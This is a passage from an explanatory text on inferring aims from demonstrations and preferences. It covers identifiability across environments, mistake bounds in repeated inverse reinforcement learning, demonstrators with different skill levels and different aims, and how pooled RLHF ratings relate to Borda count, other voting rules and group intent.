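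In general, each demonstrator has their own v, but the formula has to give the same reward for both. Let T_a be the table of probabilities of going from each state to each other state under action a, and let I be the identity matrix. For two demonstrators, labelled 1 and 2, setting the rewards equal gives an equation for every action:

(I − γ₁T¹_a) v₁ − (I − γ₂T²_a) v₂ = (log π₂(a) − log π₁(a)) / β

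The observer knows everything here except v₁ and v₂. With |S| states, that makes 2|S| unknown numbers. One of them always remains free, because adding a constant to the reward changes nobody's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the rest, and with them the reward function, exactly when:

rank of [I − γ₁T¹_a, I − γ₂T²_a], stacked over all actions = 2|S| − 1

The rank is the number of rows that can't be built from the others, so it counts how many independent facts the two demonstrators provide. The travellers' matrix has four rows:

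| | v₁ for Rome | v₁ for Oslo | v₂ for Rome | v₂ for Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Rome | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in Oslo | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Leave Rome | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Leave Oslo | −0.5 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The first three rows are independent, and the last is the sum of the first two minus the third. The rank is therefore 3, as two states require. If the second traveller were as impatient as the first, the left and right halves of the matrix would be identical and the rank would be only 2, however many equally impatient travellers were added.

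The demonstrators' environments don't have to be very different. Rolland and colleagues generated pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the condition held in all 100 trials. It also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often a move went to a random neighbouring square (40% of the time in one, 20% in the other). One demonstrator can replace two if the environment changes over time and the demonstrator adapts to it while keeping the same aim.

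However, the observer has to know how each environment works and how patient each demonstrator is. Small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the rank, so two environments may seem to satisfy the condition when they don't.

Even when the condition holds, some pairs of environments are more useful than others. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the angles between two sets, each containing the changes to the reward that a demonstrator's behaviour can't reveal in one of the environments. The smallest angle is always zero, because neither environment can reveal a constant added to the reward. The larger the second-smallest angle is, the better the recovered reward works in a new environment. This angle is about 15 degrees for the two travellers. It would be only about 4 degrees if their discount factors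 were 0.5 and 0.6, so small mistakes about their behaviour would lead to much larger mistakes about their aim.

According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward learned in one environment is guaranteed to transfer to others that closely resemble it. If a system will only meet minor variations of its training environment, its designer may therefore not need to vary that environment much.

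### What no demonstrator can reveal

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward if the next value of some part of the environment depends only on that part's current value. This holds even if that part behaves differently in each demonstrator's environment.

For example, if the traveller likes summer, this adds the same amount to the value of every plan, because nothing she does makes summer come sooner. Her choices can show that she prefers Rome to Oslo in winter, but not how much she minds winter itself. Many real problems have variables that the person choosing cannot affect, including the weather, customer demand and the stock market.

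The harm depends on what the system will be able to do. An assistant that only moves her between Rome and Oslo doesn't need to know how much she likes summer, but one that can also send her to Sydney in January does, because she can then choose the season.

Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the more modest question of whether every reward function that fits the demonstrators would also lead to optimal behaviour in a particular new environment. They prove that this holds exactly when watching a demonstrator in the new environment would not rule out any more reward functions. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. Demonstrators under four different wind patterns left the reward ambiguous, and adding more demonstrators didn't reduce the ambiguity. But a system trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally under a wind pattern that none of the demonstrators had faced.

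Assuming that the reward depends on only a few features also reduces ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues applied this to a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest as outside factors change its productivity. The model has 400 states and 20 actions, so an unrestricted reward function consists of 8,000 numbers. Two demonstrators gave a rank of 552, below the required 799. When they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the firm's sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two demonstrators were enough to recover the three weights exactly.

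The flight example relies on a similar assumption, since w is the one unknown if only price and hours matter. But the designer may care about something that isn't on the list. If the traveller also cares about legroom, an observer who leaves it out will explain the choices with price and hours alone, and may become very confident in the wrong weights.

Even with the right features, one environment may not reveal all the weights, as in the earlier example without overnight flights. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove this more generally for feedback from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and uses of an off switch. If a second environment offers trade-offs between features that the first doesn't, some wrong reward functions will fit even unlimited feedback of all these kinds from the first environment,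 although feedback from the second would rule them out.

Larian and colleagues show that, with unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons narrow down the reward more than other types of feedback, because they can rank two bad behaviours against each other. But when they allowed only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed it down most, because each one implies that the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as every alternative.

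They also tested how much it helps to choose the environments well. They generated 50 small grid worlds with the same reward function and set aside 10 for testing. Their method picks environments that together reveal as much as possible about the weights, then picks the most useful feedback within each. The learned rewards caused no regret in the test environments, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantial regret. For demonstrations, the method used 4.3 environments on average, compared with 5.2 for random selection, so its advantage came from which environments it used rather than how many. The method relies on a teacher who knows the true reward and never makes mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how much a good choice of tasks can achieve, but not how an observer who doesn't know the reward could make that choice.

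### When the observer chooses the tasks

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the observer chooses the environments without knowing the reward. In the paper's example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava, and the observer designs each new maze based on what it has learned so far. Combining the demonstrations revealed all the goals and most of the lava. In games, an observer who is also a player can vary the situation the other player faces by changing its own strategy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses this to learn the other player's reward.

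Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how few tasks an observer could need to infer the part of a person's reward that is the same in every task. They call this part θ. It covers things that are hard to write down, like courtesy to other drivers. The rest of the reward, R, is specific to each task, and the observer already knows it. For a self-driving car, R might be a reward for parking successfully.

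Suppose the traveller's θ for a month in Rome is somewhere between −1 and 1, with Oslo fixed at 0. The observer offers her a bonus R for each month in Rome, which may be negative, and asks her to choose one of the two cities for good. If she picks Rome, θ + R must be at least 0. The observer can then do a binary search, setting each bonus so that the answer halves the remaining range. If her true θ is 0.3, the search goes as follows:

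| Demonstration | Bonus for Rome | Her choice | Remaining range for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Rome | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | Oslo | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | Rome | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | Oslo | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.313 | Oslo | 0.25 to 0.313 |
| 6 | −0.281 | Rome | 0.281 to 0.313 |
| 7 | −0.297 | Rome | 0.297 to 0.313 |

After n demonstrations, the middle of the range is within 1/2ⁿ of the truth. The error is at most 0.016 after six demonstrations and 0.008 after seven, so guaranteeing an accuracy of ε = 0.01 takes seven. In general, the number of demonstrations needed grows as log(1/ε).

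Seven demonstrations are enough for any number of states because Amin and colleagues count a person's complete behaviour in a task as one demonstration. With a thousand cities, the observer would run a thousand searches at once, and each demonstration would include a choice for every city. The observer would therefore need only seven tasks, but those could include thousands of decisions.

The search also relies on the traveller never making a mistake. If she had picked Rome by accident in the second demonstration, the range would have become 0.5 to 1, and no later answer could have corrected it. Mistakes are likely, because the questions get harder as the range narrows. In the seventh demonstration, the cities differ by only 0.003 a month, so under the noisy-choice model she would choose almost at random unless β were very high. With real people, an observer would have to repeat the close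 questions many times, and the earlier averaging calculations would apply.

### When the tasks come from outside

Designers usually can't choose which tasks come next. Amin and colleagues model this by having the system propose a behaviour for each new task. If the proposal is worse than the best behaviour by more than ε, the person notices and demonstrates what they wanted. Amin and colleagues then ask how many such mistakes the system can make in total.

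Suppose there are d features, and let x be the amount of each feature that a behaviour produces, so that the behaviour is worth (θ + R)·x. The system keeps track of a region that contains the true θ. The region is an ellipsoid, which is an oval in d dimensions, and the system acts as if θ were at its centre, c. Suppose it proposes x when the person wanted x*. The system chose x because it was at least as good as x* according to c, but according to the true θ it was worse by more than ε:

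(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0

(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε

This means that θ lies on a known side of a flat cut through the centre of the ellipsoid. The system discards the other half, draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains and continues from its new centre. Each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). But no cut ever removes a point whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume can't shrink forever. Comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible one limits the number of mistakes:

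mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

The limit on mistakes grows on the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 76 mistakes for two features and about 1,570 for ten. It holds even if an adversary chooses a million tasks for the system.

Amin and colleagues also prove that some mistakes are unavoidable. An adversary can ask about one feature at a time and set R so that the true weight is equally likely to make either answer right. Any system then gets about half the answers wrong, so one round through all d features causes about d/2 mistakes and halves the remaining range for each weight. Reaching accuracy ε takes about log(1/ε) rounds, so the total is at least on the order of d log(1/ε). For ten features and seven rounds, that is about 35 mistakes. The proofs don't show where the best possible method falls between 35 and 1,570 mistakes.

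A system can make few mistakes without identifying the designer's aim. If the same task keeps coming up, the system can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it won't learn anything more about θ. It may then fail when an unfamiliar task arrives. The limit on mistakes covers only their total number, not when they happen or how serious each one is, so a long run without mistakes is weak evidence that a system has learned what its designer wants.

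The guarantee also gets weaker when the person demonstrates a single example instead of revealing the average result of their whole policy. One example depends partly on luck, so the system has to average over a batch of mistakes before each cut, and the limit on mistakes then grows roughly as d²/ε². Amin and colleagues have the person start each example from the state where the system went wrong, because someone who starts from the beginning might never reach that state.

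### Demonstrators who differ in skill

People who share an aim may not be equally good at achieving it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) proves that if standard inverse reinforcement learning treats such people as one expert and each provides the same number of demonstrations, the resulting system performs only as well as their average.

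A natural improvement is to estimate each person's skill and give more weight to the better ones. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates skill levels together with a single policy that it assumes everyone is aiming for. Skill can vary with the situation, since one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. At the highest skill level, a demonstrator acts optimally, and near the lowest, almost at random. The method therefore assumes that unskilled people make random errors, which doesn't account for consistent mistakes, such as always loading the dishwasher the wrong way.

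Beliaev and Pedarsani allow for both kinds of error. In their model, demonstrator i acts on the reward θ + bᵢ, where θ is the shared aim and bᵢ is a personal bias, and has their own rationality parameter βᵢ. The method looks for the θ, bᵢ and βᵢ that make all the demonstrations most probable. It adjusts each person's bias until the model reproduces that person's behaviour, and adjusts θ to fit everyone at once, giving more weight to people with a high βᵢ.

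But the demonstrations alone don't determine how much of the behaviour comes from the shared aim and how much from biases. Suppose three travellers act as if an hour were worth $0.50, $0.70 and $1.20. The shared value could be $0.70, with biases of −$0.20, $0 and $0.50, but it could also be $2, with everyone biased downwards. Beliaev and Pedarsani handle this by penalising large biases. A penalty on the squared biases would put the shared value here at the average, $0.80, which would be too low if everyone were biased downwards. The estimate is correct only if the biases cancel out, so Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that their method finds the true reward.

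In a small grid simulation with demonstrators whose biases were random and averaged zero, the method performed 30.3% better than standard inverse reinforcement learning across a range of skill levels. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with biased and imprecise demonstrators, it scored 1.56 times as much as the best demonstrator, while a standard method scored 0.96 times as much.

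Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested their method on recordings of people playing two Atari games. The recordings' colours and timing didn't match the simulator's. Adding the recordings to an expert system's demonstrations raised the method's score in Space Invaders from 768 to 910, while the standard method stayed at about 755. This suggests that the method can learn something useful from flawed data. But the test measured performance, not the inferred reward, which they examined only on the grid.

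### What a limit on someone's errors rules out

An observer who knows roughly how good a demonstrator is can learn from them without modelling their mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the observer knows a limit ξ on how much worse each of the others does. They give the example of a racing team with data from both professional and less experienced drivers.

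In the simplest example, the optimal expert takes action A₁ and a weaker one takes A₂. The optimal expert's choice shows that r(A₁) ≥ r(A₂). The weaker expert's choice, together with the limit, shows that A₂ is worse by at most ξ, so r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ξ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.1, this second constraint rules out 81% of the reward pairs that fit the optimal expert's choice.

A weaker demonstrator helps only if they sometimes act differently from the optimal one and the limit is tight. A near-expert with an unusual style can therefore be more informative than a second perfect expert. But the observer needs data from every additional demonstrator, and Poiani and colleagues prove that the observer can need much more of it when the weaker ones behave unpredictably. The limits also show only that any difference between the two actions is small, so other evidence is needed to show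 that the actions aren't equally good.

In practice, there may be no optimal demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) don't assume there is one and keep only the limit on each demonstrator's loss. Their feasible reward set contains every reward function under which all the demonstrators' losses are within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set or leave it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator has a low enough limit and spends enough time on things that no earlier demonstrator has done.

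Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the set gets to the reward functions that make the truly optimal behaviour best. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are low. The second doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Suppose the truly optimal behaviour would lose more than δ under some wrong reward function. The observer can rule out that function if, under it, some demonstrator does worse than the truly optimal behaviour by more than the demonstrator's limit minus δ, because the demonstrator's total loss would then exceed their known limit. If every such reward function can be ruled out this way, the truly optimal behaviour loses at most δ under any reward function that remains. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough for this.

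Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 hidden portals, some of which were shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, so everyone was far from optimal, but together they knew all 20. The researchers measured how much the truly optimal behaviour would lose under the inferred reward. This loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A standard method that pooled the same demonstrations improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it favours common behaviour and 19 of the 20 demonstrators took the wrong action for any one portal.

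The other experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and simulated demonstrators. Each demonstrator used one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made wrong calls to the other four. The trained model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The pooled method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These results are encouraging, but they depend on more than the limits. Suppose three people each use a different one of three tools correctly, and all errors count equally. Each person makes two errors under the true reward but only one under a reward that favours the wrong calls. The second reward therefore satisfies every limit that the true one does, and something else has to exclude it. Kim and colleagues choose, from the feasible set, the reward with the largest gap between the average demonstrator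 and a baseline that they assume is much worse, such as the language model before training. This seems most likely to work when people beat the baseline only at the things they do well.

The observer also has to set the limits well, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, but they don't prove that this finds the right limits.

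### Estimating skill without being told

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that every demonstrator draws their actions from the same two policies, one good and one bad, and that people differ only in the proportions. A person's skill is the share of their actions that come from the good policy, and it doesn't need to be known in advance.

Suppose Ann's skill is 90% and Ben's is 10%. An action that only the good policy produces will then be nine times as common in Ann's data as in Ben's, and the reverse holds for an action that only the bad policy produces. A program that learns to guess who took each action therefore also learns to separate the two policies. Pan and colleagues start with random guesses about people's skills, use them to score the actions, use the scores to update the guesses, and repeat. The method needs people whose skills differ, since their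 data would otherwise look the same, and some actions that almost certainly come from only one of the policies.

Still, no number of unlabelled demonstrations can show which policy is the good one. Swapping the policies' labels and giving Ann 10% and Ben 90% would fit the data equally well. Pan and colleagues solve this by asking an expert about a few actions, and found that asking about one worked about as well as asking about five.

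They tested the method on simulated robots with six demonstrators. When the demonstrators' skills ranged from 10% to 90%, the errors in the estimated skills were below 0.004. When all the skills were between 5% and 15%, the errors were mostly around 0.1, which is about as large as the skills themselves. In that harder test, only 43% to 79% of the actions the method first labelled as good were actually good.

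Letting the robot practise and then rescoring the demonstrations raised this to between 88% and almost 100%. However, the share of actions that Pan and colleagues labelled as good at this stage was set to match the true average skill, which a designer with unlabelled data wouldn't know. The demonstrations were also mixtures of two trained policies, exactly as the method assumes. Real people are more likely to make their own kinds of mistakes.

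In both tests, the method outperformed all the others that had to learn from the mixed data. When the demonstrators' skills varied widely, it roughly matched a standard method trained only on the good demonstrations, and it beat that method on three of the four robots. But it learns a score for how likely an action is to come from the good policy. The score shows which actions skilled people take in that environment, and it doesn't separate what they want from how the environment works. Someone who needs the aim itself, for use in a different environment, would still face the ambiguity left by the traveller's moves between Rome and Oslo.

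## Decisions by people whose aims differ

A system's designer is usually a team, and its training data may come from thousands of raters. Methods that estimate each demonstrator's skill generally assume that everyone wants the same thing. When people want different things, averaging their choices removes those differences along with their mistakes.

Suppose half of a booking assistant's users value an hour of travel at $0.20 and the other half at $1.20, and β is 1. The first group chooses ($4, 3 h) over ($2, 5 h) 17% of the time and the second group 60%, so the pooled figure is 38%. The pooled figure would be the same if everyone valued an hour at $0.76. But an assistant that used $0.76 would pick the wrong flight for the first group when choosing from the traveller's original four flights, and the wrong flight for the second group when choosing from this pair.

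### Sorting demonstrations by aim

An observer can instead look for the groups. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, start with several random reward functions, one for each group, and repeat two steps:

1. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that it came from each group.
2. Refit each group's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, giving more weight to the demonstrations that probably belong to that group.

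The first step uses Bayes' rule. Let ρ_j be group j's estimated share of the demonstrations, and let π_j(a|s) be the probability that someone with that group's reward function takes action a in state s. Then:

P(group j | demonstration) ∝ ρ_j × (product of π_j(a|s) over every step)

In the flight example, a user who takes the faster flight once has a 78% chance of being in the group that values an hour at $1.20. If the same user does it three times, the chance is 98%. So sorting users into groups works much better when the observer knows which choices came from the same person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that sorting is hopeless when the users are unlabelled and each gives as few as one comparison.

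Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated motorway. One person imitated four kinds of driver, including a safe driver and one who hit every car. The system then used a new driver's behaviour to estimate which groups that driver probably belonged to, and weighted the groups' reward functions accordingly. This worked better than learning from the new driver alone or pooling all the recordings as if one driver had made them.

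Researchers later used this method to sort students by their learning behaviour. However, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind can't handle large, continuous sets of states.

### How many groups to look for

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set the number of groups by hand. In one test they allowed five groups for demonstrations from two experts, and the method found two distinct policies and three copies. The extra groups did no harm there, but having too many can leave too little data in each, and having too few puts people with different aims in the same group.

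Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the data influence the number of groups. Before the observer examines a demonstration, the chance that it belongs to an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and the chance that it starts a new group is proportional to a constant, α. With 20 earlier demonstrations and α at 1, the chance of a new group is 1 in 21. The observer then adjusts these chances by how well each reward function explains the demonstration. The observer no longer has to fix the number of groups, but must choose α.

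Choi and Kim compared the methods on another simulated road, with three drivers who had different aims:

| Method | Average regret | Average number of groups found |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward function for each demonstration | 0.52 | – |
| Sorting into at most three groups | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| Sorting into at most six groups | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Letting the data influence the number | 0.35 | 3.3 |

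Giving the older method the correct number of groups produced the worst result, because it often got stuck with two groups and merged drivers who wanted different things. Sorting people badly can therefore give much worse results than not sorting them at all.

More recent methods share information between groups. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds groups as needed but uses the same learned features for all of them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method that pools feedback within each group while still assigning people to groups, which helps when each person gives little feedback.

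*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups demonstrations by how similar the behaviour looks, then infers a reward function for each group. It compares this method with a leading one that needs the number of groups in advance. On a simulated pushing task with six true groups, the leading method's grouping scored 0.90 out of 1 when set to six groups, 0.74 when set to three and 0.62 when set to twelve. The new method scored 1.00 without being given the number.

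On a reaching task with six aims, the new method found twelve groups, because the robot arm had sometimes bent its elbow one way and sometimes the other for each aim. Mone and colleagues count this as a success, since both postures were in the data and a user might want to choose between them. For inferring intent, the result is more of a warning, because the true reward depended only on the fingertip's position. People who want the same thing can go about it differently, and they can also differ in care and knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists expertise, attention, values and consistency as ways in which raters vary, and of these only values are a difference in aim.

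### What one reward function recovers from pooled ratings

Developers of language models usually skip the sorting and fit a single reward function to comparisons from many raters, using the noisy-choice model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what this procedure recovers when the raters disagree.

Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, and let r be the fitted reward. If every pair comes up equally often, the best fit satisfies this condition for each option a:

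sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = sum over b of p(a, b)

The left side is the expected number of comparisons a wins under the model if it is compared once with every other option, and the right side is the number it actually wins on average. The left side increases with r(a), so the fitted reward ranks the options by their average win rate.

Developers who fit one reward function to their raters' pooled comparisons are in effect combining the raters' preferences by Borda count, whether or not they intend to. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the options are ranked by total points.

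A developer might instead have wanted to rank options by the raters' average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. The rankings can disagree if some options matter much more to some people than to others, even when the majority in every pair prefers the option with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

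### A mild majority and a badly affected minority

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to university in the United States. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the answers for most students but badly harms the rest.

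Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse a case with the same structure. Suppose 70% of students gain 1 unit of utility if the chatbot leaves out the grant, and 30% lose some larger amount. Each student compares the two versions once, with β at 1. For various sizes of loss, the results are:

| Loss to each low-income student | Comparisons won by leaving it out | Fitted reward for leaving it out | True average utility of leaving it out |
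|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | +0.37 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 53% | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51% | +0.05 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 51% | +0.05 | −29.3 |

The fitted reward stays positive however large the loss gets. A student who loses 10 already votes to keep the information almost every time, so raising the loss to 100 hardly changes the vote. Adding more students doesn't help either, because even a million comparisons would give the same percentages.

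Aouad and colleagues also derive how much each person influences the fitted weights. If the differences between the options' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of everyone's true weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the average of p(1 − p) over their choices. This same quantity made close calls informative about a single traveller. Across many people, those who hardly care have the most influence, while those who care so much that they never waver have almost none.

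Discounting strong preferences isn't always bad, since, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also point out that raters in a Borda election can have a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by putting a strong rival of their favourite in last place.

### Other ways to combine preferences

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, offers many rules. In their example, 23 voters rank three options:

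| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Under instant-runoff voting, C drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The ranked pairs rule compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, which forms a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest result, A over B, so B wins.

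Each rule is reasonable, but each picks a different winner from the same ballots. Arrow's impossibility theorem explains why every rule has drawbacks. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank A against B based only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these requirements let one person decide everything. The Borda count doesn't rank each pair independently of the other options, so a third answer can change which of two answers a reward model prefers.

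Gölz and colleagues compare methods by how much average utility they can lose in the worst case. The best method they study, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons. For the 23 voters, this means answering A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Against this mixture, each option wins and loses equally often. The drawbacks are that the system answers at random and mostly avoids the option that the Borda count ranks first.

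Some loss is inevitable. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person gives one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a ratio between the best possible average utility and the achieved one that is lower than:

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

When β is 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 39% of the possible average. Nash learning matches this limit given enough data. For large β, the usual method's worst case is at least about twice as bad. It can be far worse if the system must also stay close to its starting model, as developers normally require.

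With only two options, Nash learning follows the majority, so it would still leave out the Pell Grant. The sign estimator that Aouad and colleagues propose would also leave it out. It picks the reward function that agrees with the most comparisons, which gives the right ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, but the students' utilities aren't. In a simulation based on real people, where the symmetry wasn't guaranteed, the method still reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But its guaranteed error shrinks only as 1/n^(1/3), so halving the error may take eight times as much data instead of four.

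Other remedies keep the groups separate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a reward function to each group of raters and then does as well as possible for the worst-off group. That would preserve the grant information, but it lets a small group with extreme preferences overrule everyone else. It also requires rewards on a common scale, and we can't tell from a group's choices whether it cares a lot or chooses carefully.

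Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the system answer different groups differently. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single coffee would have been 1.08 times as good as what the system chose, compared with 1.28 times under Nash learning. The developer has to know which groups each user belongs to, in training and in use, and small groups need a lot of data. The approach also doesn't help when a team must choose one design for everybody.

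Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that can work without group labels. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range is a sign that people disagree. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which half of the ratings were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, using each half separately and both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot.

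| Ratings used in training | How often the model preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, with one score for each answer | 25% | 68% |
| Both, judging each answer by the low end of its range | 13% | 66% |

The ranges were wider for the pooled data, so the model detected the conflict without data on which question each rater had answered. Using the low end of the range roughly halved the rate of harmful preferences and slightly reduced helpfulness. But training on the harmlessness ratings alone gave an even lower rate, and a developer who had recorded which question each rater answered could have used that information directly.

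### When a team's votes contradict each other

A small team can have a similar problem even if its members trust each other and vote honestly. Suppose three designers must decide whether their flight assistant should book without asking the user first. They all agree it should do so only if its predictions are good enough and wrong bookings are easy to cancel.

| | Are the predictions good enough? | Are wrong bookings easy to cancel? | Should it book without asking? |
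|---|---|---|---|
| Designer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Designer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each designer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An observer who read only the team's votes on the two conditions would conclude that it wants the assistant to book without asking, while one who read only the final vote would conclude the opposite. Someone who read both might decide that the team has no coherent aim, even though every member has one. Similarly, the 23 voters would fail a consistency test because their majority preferences form a cycle, although no individual's preferences do.

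The team could let the votes on the conditions decide, or it could let the final vote decide and give no collective reason for it. Either way, it overrides a majority on something. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected like this, no procedure can always answer all of them consistently if it allows members any consistent views, counts members equally and treats every question the same way.

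### Whether a group has an intent at all

Lawyers have long argued about whether a legislature has a single intent, because courts often interpret a law by asking what the legislature intended. Sceptics think there is usually no such intent to find. The American legal scholar Max Radin argued in 1930 that a few people write a law, and that those who vote for it often have different ideas about what it means. In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle added an argument from voting theory, that when majority preferences form a cycle, the outcome may depend on the order of the votes.

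If the 23 voters first choose between A and B and then compare the winner with C, they end up with C. If they start with B and C, they end up with A, and if they start with C and A, they end up with B. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three results. An observer who sees only the final decision may be learning about the intent of whoever set the order, not the group's.

In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), the legal scholar Richard Ekins defends legislative intent against the sceptics by arguing that it is the plan in the proposal that the legislature's members jointly adopt, not the sum of their private wishes. The members can all see that plan even if they have different reasons for supporting it. List and Pettit also argue that groups can have aims of their own. A group that reliably notices when its decisions conflict and revises one of them behaves much like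 a person with a stable aim.

Each side seems right about some groups. If the three designers discuss their votes and agree that wrong bookings are too hard to cancel, they will have a shared intent about booking without asking. No analysis of their earlier votes could have found it, because it didn't exist yet. A product team with a written specification and someone responsible for resolving conflicts plausibly has an intent, while thousands of raters who never meet and cannot notice or settle their disagreements probably do not. Their pooled ratings still have statistical regularities, but these result from a counting rule that none of the raters chose.

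### Which principle wins when two conflict

Developers often write their aims down as principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. The list gives little guidance on what to do when two principles conflict, so the priorities have to come from outside it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measure the priorities that raters apply in practice.

They took two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers for safety training, and 21 principles from an earlier project that asked the public for input. For each pair and each principle, they asked the language model GPT-4o which answer followed the principle better, or whether neither clearly did. At least two principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs. On the rest, either the principles that applied all favoured the same answer or none applied.

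For any two principles c and d, they then calculated how often c wins:

share of wins for c over d = (conflicts between c and d where the rater sided with c) / (all conflicts between c and d where the rater made a choice)

Finally, they gave each principle a weight, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two weights predicts how often one principle beats the other. The formula is the noisy-choice model with principles in place of options. For example, if avoiding harm beats being helpful in 75% of conflicts, their weights differ by 1.1. If being helpful also beats being obedient 75% of the time, the model predicts that avoiding harm beats being obedient 90% of the time.

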